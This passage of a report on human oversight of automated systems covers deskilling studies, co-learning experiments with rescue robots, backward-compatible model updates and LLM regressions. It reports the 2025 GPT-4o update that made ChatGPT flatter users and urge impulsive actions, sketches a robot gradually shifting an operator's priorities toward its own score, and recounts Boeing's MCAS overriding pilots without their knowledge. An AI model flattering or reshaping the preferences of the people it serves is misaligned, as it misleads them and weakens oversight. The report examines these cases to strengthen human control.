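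A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
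|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but the remaining gain almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor performed each examination. The result does not rule out a loss either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall to roughly 23%, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

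Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. When the Polish doctors' unaided work got worse, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. However, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had high detection rates at the start kept improving without AI. That study was not randomised either, but it makes a general loss of skill during AI use less likely.

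Comparing the same doctors before and after AI exposure also leaves out what they would have learned without it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as making worse unassisted decisions than one would have made without ever having had assistance. By this definition, a trainee whose rate rose from 32% to 36% has been deskilled if ordinary practice without AI would have raised it to 40%. Detecting this requires a comparable group that never uses AI, which none of the three studies had. The studies give reason to test doctors' unaided skill, but they don't provide a good estimate of how much AI use reduces it.

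### Learning a skill with AI help

People who work with a capable machine from the start may never acquire the skill to step in. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, got a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks, with web search allowed, and then took a quiz without AI.

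The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, about 15% of the total, although Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. The group was not significantly faster either. The gap was largest for questions about debugging, which is worrying because people who supervise AI-written code have to find its errors. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned.

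Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
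| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. Programmers who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it, which fits the idea that people learn from trying to understand the code and not just from spending time on it. The experiment covered one library and about an hour of work, with a quiz straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the whole job to leave people with even less understanding, but they tested only a chat assistant.

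Larger trials had similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people who had practised fractions with a chatbot later solved 57% of the test problems alone, compared with 74% for people who had practised without one. But the exclusion rules had probably removed more weak participants from the group without AI. A second experiment fixed this and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%. Most of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI.

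In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles. Those who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help gained more skill. How often they asked made no detectable difference once that share was taken into account. Results with help also overstated how well people later did alone, so a search operator's good record with the robot is weak evidence that they could manage without it.

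Some studies found no harm from AI help, or even a benefit. Trattner cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people did better with AI and no worse after losing it. Trattner also cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, in which a tutor designed to support learning avoided most of the harm that an unrestricted chatbot caused. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later independent colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally, though the study covered only six doctors. AI help therefore doesn't have to prevent learning, but the danger is greatest when it gives people the answer before they have tried to find it.

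### Countermeasures

Scheduled unaided practice is the most direct remedy for skill loss. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off, and to audit doctors' performance separately with and without it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, describes deskilling as easy to remedy in principle, because people can resume the practice that the machine displaced. This remedy helps less if someone never had the skill.

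In the Polish study, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without the software after it arrived. If their skill really declined, that much unaided work did not prevent it, possibly because doctors don't normally get feedback on the adenomas they overlook. Practice on recorded cases with known answers would provide that feedback without denying any patient a useful tool. A search team could do the same with heat images from past missions.

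Simulators let people practise failures that are too rare or dangerous to learn from on the job. According to Bainbridge, a primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies for working out what is wrong as well as fixed responses to known failures. Operators are there to handle the cases that procedures leave out, and learning only to follow procedures prepares them poorly for those cases.

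Rotating operators between supervising the robot and working by hand would also give them practice, though the evidence is indirect. Bainbridge cites research in which even motivated people could not keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, which is a reason to keep supervising shifts short. But rotation also spreads rare events over more people, so it can't replace simulated failures. If a team has 12 real takeovers a year, four operators sharing them equally get only three each.

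**Asking for a human judgement first** builds practice into ordinary work. For example, the operator marks a heat image as "person" or "no person" before the robot's label appears. The results of Liu and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues make this promising, but in both cases people chose how to use the help rather than being assigned a method. Trattner proposes a test that would randomly assign people who check whether claims are true to see the AI's verdict first, judge the evidence first, practise without AI, or do something unrelated. Everyone would later judge new claims alone. Until someone runs such a test, it is unclear how much skill the method preserves. Asking first also takes time, so it suits a sample of unhurried cases better than a handover that must happen within seconds.

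### When the machine is better

All these measures assume that human skill is worth having as a check. Bainbridge pointed out that if a plant installs a computer because it decides better and faster than people, an operator cannot check in real time whether each decision is right, and it is unclear whose judgement should prevail when they disagree. She called this "an impossible task". The computer could decide by methods and at a speed that people can follow, but this would give up some of its advantage.

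An operator who is less accurate than the robot can still be useful if the team handles disagreement well. Suppose that in 1,000 rooms with a victim, the robot misses 20 and the operator, looking at the same images, misses 100. If the operator's judgement always prevails, the team misses 100. If the team searches again whenever either of them sees a person, and their errors are independent, it misses only 2 (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10). This rule produces more false alarms, and it helps less if the same smoke misleads both the robot and the operator. It also works only when one answer is clearly safer, such as searching again, so it can't settle which of two injured people to reach first.

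People can therefore control a machine that is better than they are at the task, but they need to know what it is supposed to achieve, recognise conditions it has not been tested in, contribute facts it lacks, and stop it in time. The search operator may be worse than the robot at reading heat images but still know that a family lives on the third floor, or that the robot has never worked in this much dust. Whether the operator must also be able to do the task alone depends on what happens after the machine stops. The table adapts Bainbridge's advice on shutting down a plant.

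| When the machine fails | What people need |
|---|---|
| Stopping is safe and cheap | The ability to recognise the failure and stop the machine |
| The work must go on, and there are minutes to spare | Enough skill to do the task, regular practice, and time to understand the situation |
| The work must go on within seconds | A reliable automatic response, with people contributing at most a few well-drilled actions |

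Bainbridge advises against building the system if the last row applies, no reliable automatic response exists, and failure would be unacceptable. The search robot can be in different rows on the same day. In a stable building it can stop and wait for a rescuer, so an operator who steers badly does little harm. But on a staircase that may collapse in five minutes, someone has to be able to drive it out.

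## How people and machines learn to work together

The search operator's trust and skill can change even if the robot always behaves the same way. Some machines also adapt to their users, so each side keeps reacting to changes in the other. Suppose the robot's software learns that the operator answers faster with one picture than with four, and starts sending one. The operator comes to assume that a single picture means a clear case, and stops asking for more. The operator now sees less before making a judgement, though nobody decided on this arrangement and no approval document mentions it.

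### Co-learning and co-adaptation

Van Zoelen's 2025 dissertation, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, defines co-learning as a process in which a human and a machine adapt to each other while they work and can then consolidate, share and keep the adaptations that succeed. The first part, *co-adaptation*, often happens without either partner representing it explicitly. In the second part, the partners communicate about what has changed and update their shared picture of how the team works. *Becoming Team Members* (Van Zoelen, Van Den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) describes the two parts as alternating stages. The dissertation also distinguishes a slower process, co-evolution.

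| Process | Typical duration | Does the result last? | Is learning the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-adaptation | Seconds to hours | Not necessarily, and probably not in other contexts | No, it follows from working together and wanting to do better |
| Co-learning | Hours to weeks | Yes, possibly in other contexts too | Yes |
| Co-evolution | Weeks to years | Perhaps for a while, but it may keep changing | No |

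The difference matters for control because a supervisor can review an arrangement only if someone has noticed it. An unspoken habit can still last a long time. The operator's reading of single pictures could start as co-adaptation one afternoon and become co-evolution over a year without going through the stage in which someone talks about it.

### Stable patterns and sudden shifts

Van Zoelen found that two adaptive partners converge gradually on a good way of working less often than they settle into one collaboration pattern, a stable way of working together, and then switch abruptly to another.

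In the first experiment, 18 people each crossed a field with a robot on a leash. The team started with 60 points, lost one per second until it reached the far side, and gained 10 for each virtual object it picked up. Only the robot had the locations of the objects, and only the person could see how far it was to the finish. An experimenter steered the robot according to fixed rules. When the leash was tight, the robot followed the person, and when it was loose, the robot followed its own route or headed for an object.

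The videos showed 34 kinds of interaction. Ten were stable situations, such as the person leading, 17 were sudden adaptations, five were gradual adaptations, and in the other two the partners negotiated by repeatedly pulling and giving way. A sound that announced an object, a tug on the leash or the approaching finish could trigger a change. One participant took over the search for objects immediately after the robot drove over their feet. Because these are counts of types of behaviour and not of how often each occurred, we can't tell from them what share of all changes were sudden. The robot followed fixed rules, so only the human was learning.

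The robot did learn in the second experiment, in which 24 people worked with a simulated robot to free a victim from under a pile of rocks. It used reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn the best scores. It chose among three ready-made strategies: picking up all kinds of rocks, leaving the large ones alone for a while, or breaking them. The team lost points for time and for harm to the victim, so every score was negative. Because an untried strategy counted as zero, the robot tried each strategy in turn during the first three runs, then began to choose by results.

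Participants rated the collaboration lower in the second and third runs, when the robot used the two strategies that were harder to understand, and higher once the person and the robot had more experience. The ratings fell again when a new level introduced a rock that nobody could pick up, and then recovered. Most of the robots ended up with similar strategies, but a robot was more likely to learn to stay with a particular strategy if the person adapted to it.

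This can lock a team into a mediocre pattern. Suppose strategy A scores −40 on the first try and strategy B scores −45. The robot picks A, the person gets used to it, and the score rises to −25, which gives the robot even more reason to keep A. Each partner is responding sensibly to the other, but the team will never find out that B could have reached −10 with the same practice.

It also means that a team's record may look steady for months and then change in an afternoon. If real teams behave like those in the experiments, a supervisor should review how the team works after a near miss or a job in an unfamiliar building, as well as at fixed intervals.

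Learning together can also fail. In a third experiment, six people practised a handover with a robot arm that was learning at the same time. Only three of the six pairs met all five of the researchers' requirements for co-learning: a shared goal, learning in step with each other, mutual dependence, adaptability and transparency.

### Writing a pattern down

In the first two experiments, the partners could not discuss the patterns they had developed, which may be one reason they often abandoned good ones. *Ontology-Based Reflective Communication for Shared Human-AI Recognition of Emergent Collaboration Patterns* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) presents an ontology for discussing such patterns, which is a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them so that software can process what people enter. A person who notices a useful pattern describes it on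 a screen using this vocabulary, and the machine can then carry out its part whenever the pattern applies.

People who watched videos of a human and an agent at work were able to recognise patterns and define them in the ontology. The test also revealed some gaps, and van Zoelen and colleagues suggest adding the conditions before and after each task, as well as actions that partners carry out in parallel. With the conditions included, the search team might record its handling of doubtful pictures like this:

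| Part of the pattern | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starts when | The robot detects a warm shape and cannot classify it reliably |
| Robot | Stops and sends four pictures, including one raw heat image |
| Operator | Chooses "person", "no person" or "look again" |
| Ends when | The robot has received an answer and confirmed it |

Once the entry records a habit, the operator, a colleague or an inspector can object to it. The entry would also have revealed the switch from four pictures to one.

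In a later experiment, van Zoelen compared teams with and without this tool. The teams with the tool improved more over time, but the advantage disappeared in more complex situations. People rated the collaboration much more highly when they had the tool. They also used it to direct the machine, which ended the mutual adaptation seen in the other teams.

This was a drawback for studying co-learning, but it may well be an advantage for human control, because a written pattern gives people prior control and others can inspect it later. However, the machine contributes less of what it has learned itself. That seems acceptable for decisions about victims, but not for how the robot walks around a puddle.

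### Learning design patterns

Teams can also learn through interactions designed for that purpose. A *learning design pattern* is a reusable description of such an interaction, much as a team design pattern describes a division of work. It specifies what each partner should do when one lacks knowledge that the other has.

Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, tested three such patterns with 45 people. Each participant worked with a simulated robot to rescue earthquake victims. The researchers gave the partners different knowledge. The participant knew that mud slows movement and that a severely wounded victim needs two carriers. The robot's program included the facts that it takes two to move a jammed door and that standing in a doorway protects against aftershocks.

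About half of the participants had to learn from the robot's behaviour alone. The others received up to three further prompts, each of which came only if the previous one had no effect. Before an aftershock, the sequence was as follows:

| Step | What happens | What it is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cue | The robot goes to a doorway and stands still | Signal that something is about to happen |
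| Explanation | The robot sends "I am taking shelter for an upcoming earthquake" | Give the reason for the behaviour |
| Assignment | The robot asks the participant to walk to the nearest doorway | Get the participant to act |
| Reflection | Headquarters points out that the robot is standing in a doorway and asks why | Make the participant work out the reason |

People could teach the robot in a similar way. They could stand next to a wounded victim as a cue, or send the robot an explanation or a request from a menu. The robot did not really learn from this. The researchers had programmed in advance what would count as a lesson and how the robot's behaviour would then change, so the experiment tested only the human part of co-learning.

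Participants who received the extra prompts understood the aftershocks much better:

| What participants knew or noticed | Cue only | Cue and further prompts |
|---|---|---|
| How to tell that an aftershock is coming | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 |
| When a red cross, the mark of having been hit, appears | 3 of 22 | 11 of 20 |
| Where the robot will be during an aftershock | 12 of 22 | 23 of 23 |
| That they should stand in a doorway themselves | 9 of 22 | 20 of 23 |
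| That mud slows the robot down | 7 of 22 | 15 of 23 |
| That the robot did not at first know severely wounded victims need two carriers | 14 of 22 | 14 of 23 |

Part of this result is unsurprising, since the robot's message more or less contains the answer to the first question. The more useful finding is that the cue worked badly without the message. Many people in the cue-only group saw the robot in the doorway and thought it was doing nothing. Eleven took the shaking screen as the warning, although the aftershock had already begun by then. An operator could just as easily think a search robot is stuck when it has stopped because of a gas leak.

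The extra prompts also increased the workload, from an average of 6.64 to 9.74 on a 20-point scale. But participants with the prompts were hit by aftershocks less often, about 8.5 times compared with about 11. That was the only significant difference in performance. They also moved through mud less, but that difference could have been due to chance. Everyone who finished had by definition saved all the victims. The two groups rated the quality of the collaboration about the same.

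Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that the extra effort was a sign of learning that would bring benefits with longer training. That is possible, but the results would look the same if the messages had only given participants more to read. Participants with prompts reported attending more to what the robot communicated, but not to what it did. This is a reason to keep messages few and tied to visible behaviour if a team wants its operator to watch the robot.

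### Treating the robot as a tool

An earlier study, *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2022), found that people can understand a robot better without the team performing better. It analysed data from 31 people who each carried out two rescue missions with a robot. The participants believed the robot was autonomous, but a hidden experimenter controlled it according to a strict protocol. In the first mission, an aftershock made the earlier inspection of some buildings out of date, and the robot carried on as if nothing had happened.

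Between the missions, 16 of the participants went through two learning design patterns. In one, they asked the robot to report on the action that had confused them, and it displayed the beliefs, goals and intentions behind that action. In the other, they completed a rule of the form "if an earthquake hits, then ...", and the robot displayed step by step how the rule would change its behaviour. Thirteen of the 16 wrote a correct rule.

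After the second mission, all 16 people who had done the exercises could explain the robot's response to the earthquake, compared with 6 of the 15 who had not. Both groups did better on the second mission than on the first, but the exercises did not improve the ratings of the collaboration or the team's performance.

In the second mission, the robot inspected the right buildings for both groups, regardless of any rule a participant had written. Nine people in the group that had taught it said it had improved, but only two in the other group did. They were answering an open question, so others may have noticed the change without mentioning it. Still, the difference suggests that people can miss a real change in a machine they work with unless something directs their attention to it.

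Schoonderwoerd and colleagues observed that many participants treated the robot as a tool, which may explain why better understanding did not help the team. The robot worked efficiently without instructions, so people had little reason to communicate with it and may have slipped into the role of supervisor. Most also wanted to correct what the robot did rather than what it knew. This suggests they had little interest in long-term learning, as they knew they would never work with the robot again.

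The 2025 experiment was partly meant to fix this. The robot now answered every message and started conversations itself, and more of the work needed both partners. Van den Bosch and colleagues report that people interacted with the robot more and felt more committed to the team than in the earlier study, although the participants and the task were also different. Performance still hardly improved, so people's attitude towards the robot can't be the whole explanation.

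Schoonderwoerd and colleagues also consider a simpler explanation, that the lesson concerned only a small part of the mission. Knowing why the robot ignores an aftershock saves time only when there is an aftershock. Other studies, including one by Demir, McNeese and Cooke, had found that awareness and understanding are associated with better team performance. The benefit may depend on how often the knowledge is needed. For human control, knowledge that is needed once a year can still be worth having if someone's life depends on it then, even though it would barely affect an average score.

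### Do people learn better with people?

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) compared 10 all-human teams with 12 teams of two people and a supposed AI called Alice. Each team's three partners steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality, with each partner controlling one kind of movement and seeing only part of the scene. The all-human teams passed through more rings, and the difference was significant in the second (p = 0.003) and third (p = 0.001) sessions but not in the first (p = 0.11).

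Qin and colleagues conclude that human teams benefit more from experience. Their evidence is weak because neither kind of team improved significantly from session to session. A gap that is significant in one session but not in another may have grown by chance, and the paper reports no direct test of whether it grew.

Alice was also a human expert playing the part of an AI, so the result is little evidence of what AI systems can do. It may show how people behave when they believe their partner is a machine. Alice's partners spoke less and moved their controls more often than people in the all-human teams, although Alice used the controls about as much as a human participant. The partners may have been trying to compensate for faults they expected Alice to have.

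Another possible explanation fits the idea of co-learning better. In the all-human teams, three beginners learned together. Alice's player already knew the task and had been trained to behave consistently, so two beginners had to adapt to a partner who adapted less to them. If that caused the difference, a machine that adjusts to its partners might do better. The results also give reason to be cautious about relying on people's impressions, since participants came to see Alice as more helpful and trustworthy over the sessions while their teams continued to score lower.

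### When a robot decides whether to follow or guide

A machine that adapts to people can also prompt them to adapt to it. In 2017, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, whose work van Zoelen cites, developed a model of mutual adaptation in which the robot estimates how willing a person is to adapt. If the person seems willing, the robot guides them towards the strategy it rates as better. Otherwise, it follows the person's strategy.

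A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. The search robot and its operator want to take different routes. There are two kinds of operator. A flexible one gives way with a probability of 0.8 each time the robot insists on its route, and a firm one with a probability of 0.1. At first the robot's software treats both kinds as equally likely, so the chance that the operator will give way is

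0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

If the operator gives way, the team saves 10 minutes. Each attempt to insist takes 3 minutes. The expected saving is 4.5 minutes, which is more than the attempt takes, so the robot insists.

Suppose the operator refuses. A firm operator is more likely to do that, so the probability that this one is flexible falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

The chance that the operator gives way next time is now about 0.23, and the expected saving from insisting is 2.3 minutes. That is less than the time lost by insisting, so the robot follows the operator. If the operator had given way instead, the probability that the operator is flexible would have risen to 0.89, and the robot would be more likely to insist the next time they disagreed.

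This has advantages over always following or always insisting. A robot that always follows will never lead the team out of a bad habit, such as strategy A in the rock experiment. One that always insists will waste time on people who don't want to change and may lose their trust.

But the calculation treats a refusal as information about the operator's character, even though the operator may have refused because of something they learned about the building, such as a neighbour having just said that a family lives on the other side. In this simplified version, that reason doesn't change the robot's estimate of which route is better. It only makes the robot less likely to insist, and with a flexible operator it may have no effect at all.

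### Changing what people do and want

A machine scored on its team's performance can raise that score by changing its own behaviour or the person's. It can change the person's behaviour without having a model of the person. The robot in the rock experiment had no such model, and its score depended only on time and harm to the victim. People still adapted to its strategy, and their adaptation reinforced that strategy.

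Such influence is often harmless or useful. The robot in the doorway changed where people stood during an aftershock, which made them better off. Teachers and colleagues change people's habits too. The four-step sequence also suggests that influence is more acceptable when it comes with an explanation, because people can check the reason and reject it. An assignment may only change what they do. Someone who follows the same instruction fifty times may form a habit without ever judging the reason for it.

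The more serious problem arises if the machine changes what people want. Suppose the operator used to search bedrooms first at night, because people sleep there, while the robot is scored on floor area covered per minute and favours corridors. At first the operator objects. But objecting takes time and giving way is easy, and after some months the operator starts to choose corridors unprompted. When asked about priorities at the end of the year, the operator says that corridors should come first.

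The tracking condition requires the system to follow human reasons, but here the operator's reasons have moved towards the system's score. If we measured only agreement, we would miss this change. Control would appear to have improved, because the operator and the robot agree, interventions are rare, and the robot's behaviour matches what the operator says they want.

None of the co-learning experiments described here measured whether people's values changed, so that risk is inferred from how the systems work. The weaker effect, on people's decisions, is better documented. In the Dutch triage study, the software agent often swayed health professionals just by giving advice, even though it did not learn.

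### Safeguards against unwanted influence

The safeguards these researchers propose are mainly meant to help teams learn. Several could also protect against influence, but the experiments did not test any of them for this. Van den Bosch and colleagues found that participants constantly made up explanations for what the robot did. One saw it walk through mud and concluded that only robots were allowed to do so. The researchers therefore recommend teaching people to question unexpected behaviour and test their assumptions. They also want machines to explain themselves and make explicit requests, and teams to review each mission together.

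Van Zoelen adds that machines should make clear what they contribute to the collaboration. In the rule exercise by Schoonderwoerd and colleagues, the robot showed how a new rule would affect its future behaviour. As a further check, a search robot could do the same for patterns it has learned by itself, and wait for approval before making them permanent.

The robot's guidance also needs limits. The robot could state its preferred route and the reason once, and then do as the operator decides. If the operator refuses, the robot could ask why, so that it can use what the operator knows about the building to update its plan and not just its estimate of the operator. The robot should not guide decisions about whom to reach first, because a score for speed or area leaves out much of what matters in them. These limits would sometimes cause delays when the robot is right and the operator rejects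 its advice.

Changes in what people want are harder to detect. On some missions, the operator could choose a route before seeing the robot's, which would show whether their judgement has shifted. The team could also write down its priorities at approval and compare them with its choices a year later. A difference would not prove that the robot caused it, because people's stated values in the triage task predicted their decisions poorly even without an agent. But if the team logs every disagreement and its outcome, a reviewer can see whether the operator changed priorities after learning something new or after repeatedly giving way to the robot.

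## What a system update does to the team

People and machines learn to work together by adjusting to each other over weeks or months. An update can change the machine overnight while the operator's habits stay the same, so the team can perform worse even if the update improves the machine.

Suppose the search operator and the robot's victim detector go through 100 images, 80 taken by day and 20 at night. The old detector gets every day image right and every night image wrong. The operator has learned this, so they check and correct its results for the night images and accept its results for the day images without checking. The manufacturer then installs a new detector that gets every night image right but 10 of the day images wrong.

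| | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Day images right | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Night images right | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Detector alone | 80 | 90 |
| Errors the operator corrects | 20 | 0 |
| Team | 100 | 90 |

The operator now spends time on night images that no longer need checking and misses all 10 new errors. Their knowledge was accurate for the old detector, which the robot no longer uses. Under the trust model described earlier, a long run of successes also makes people slow to react to new failures.

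### The compatibility score

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps:

C = answers that both versions get right / answers that the old version got right

In the example, C is 70/80, or 0.875. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The 20 night images that the new detector gets right do not raise the score, because the old one got them wrong.

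The score counts all lost answers equally, whether or not anyone relied on them. If the old detector had been right on a few night images and the new one got them wrong, C would have been lower, but the team would have been no worse off because the operator checked every night image anyway. Bansal and colleagues also define a *locally* compatible update, which makes no new errors in the cases where a particular user trusts the system. This definition is closer to what matters for control, but a developer with thousands of users can rarely know what each of them trusts.

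Ordinary training ignores the previous version. Bansal and colleagues change the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = L + λ × D

L is the usual penalty for errors. D is the same penalty, but only for examples the old version got right. An error on one of those examples therefore carries 1 + λ times the penalty of any other error.

Suppose the manufacturer can choose between the new detector above, which makes 10 errors by day, and another that makes 12 errors at night. Ordinary training counts each error as 1, so it selects the first detector, which has the lower total. With λ = 1, the day errors count double, so the second detector has the lower total, 12 against 20. It is right on only 88 images, but its compatibility score is 1, and the team gets all 100 right because the operator still checks at night.

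Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities. This did worse on all three of their datasets, partly because the old version was less accurate and its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

### What the experiments found

Bansal and colleagues studied the effect on people by having online workers inspect objects on an imaginary assembly line with an AI called Marvin. Accepting a correct label from Marvin earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label would earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

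Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Teams did better when the new version made only some of the old errors, such as those on small blue squares. When the update introduced new errors, teams did worse than they would have with the less accurate old version. Their performance then settled again as the workers learned the new pattern of errors.

The game penalised errors heavily by design, which favours compatible updates. But workers saw the result of every decision immediately. A search operator may wait days to learn that the robot missed someone, so the disruption could last longer in practice.

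Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates on real data by training one version on 200 examples and the next on 5,000. The new version was always better overall, but its compatibility scores were low:

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Will an offender commit another crime? | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.40 | 0.76 |

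Few companies would release a product trained on 200 examples, so these scores may be lower than those of ordinary updates. The shape of the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy is more useful. As Bansal and colleagues raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy. Further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy substantially only when λ was high. A developer who ignores compatibility altogether is therefore probably missing an improvement that would barely reduce accuracy.

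Users differ in what they need an update to preserve. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update that raises a system's accuracy from 70% to 90% overall but lowers it to 60% for faces makes the system worse for this doctor. Their method adds a user's own cases to the training objective:

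(1 − λ) × (all errors + errors on this user's cases) + λ × (new errors + new errors on this user's cases)

The method tries combinations of these four terms and picks the one that works best for each user on data set aside for the purpose. Compared with the general method, it improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by more than 300% for one user. In the experiment that included that user, 3 of the 10 users did slightly worse.

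These "users" were students whose answers the system predicted. They did not act on its advice, so the study gives little evidence of how a live team would perform. Personal versions would also create a new problem for a search team, because an operator who takes over a colleague's robot would be working with a detector adapted to the colleague's habits.

### Regressions in language models

Companies that build on a commercial language model often have to accept updates, because the vendor retires old versions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three successive OpenAI models on 900 test items. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so Xu and Wu gave every item to each model 50 times. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to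 chance.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
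| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even where the average rose, performance got reliably worse on at least 4.4% of items. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models passed only some of the time, so the rates may well be lower in everyday work.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on instruction following, but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring tolerated small differences in format. Someone reading the answers might never notice such a change, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

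*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found the same pattern in Google's models when they judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than its predecessor but misjudged 5.7% of the items its predecessor had judged correctly. When another Gemini model moved to version 3.5, the rate of such errors was 4.8% with a simple prompt and 11.5% with a detailed scoring guide. An update may therefore cause more new errors for teams that have written elaborate instructions around one version.

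People also rely on behaviour they never asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested updates of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found regressions in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements missing from the prompt as for those stated in it. One minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable text. A user who relied on skimmable summaries without asking for them would have had no instruction to cite when the updated model stopped producing them.

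None of these studies involved people working with the models. They show that updates break things that used to work, but not how often users fail to notice.

### Changes that users did not know about

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

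OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

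The automated tests looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the positive results. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes.

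A compatibility score based on correct answers could have missed this problem, since the update changed how the model treated people and not just what it got right. The trial with users could also have missed it, because people may rate a system more highly when it agrees with them more, even if it helps them less with their decisions.

The Boeing 737 MAX is an older and much deadlier case in which software gained authority that most of its operators did not know about. Its MCAS software, which worked against the pilots in the two crashes mentioned earlier, could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing chose not to tell the vast majority of MAX pilots that MCAS existed.

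AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that, hours after winning approval for a redesign of the MCAS software, Boeing asked the regulator to let it remove MCAS from the crew manual. Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid extra training. It would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the regulator had required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model.

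The pilots could still overrule the software by using two switches to cut power to the part of the tail that it moved, but they had to recognise the problem in time. The regulator's guidance assumed a reaction time of 3 seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated the 10-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the regulator.

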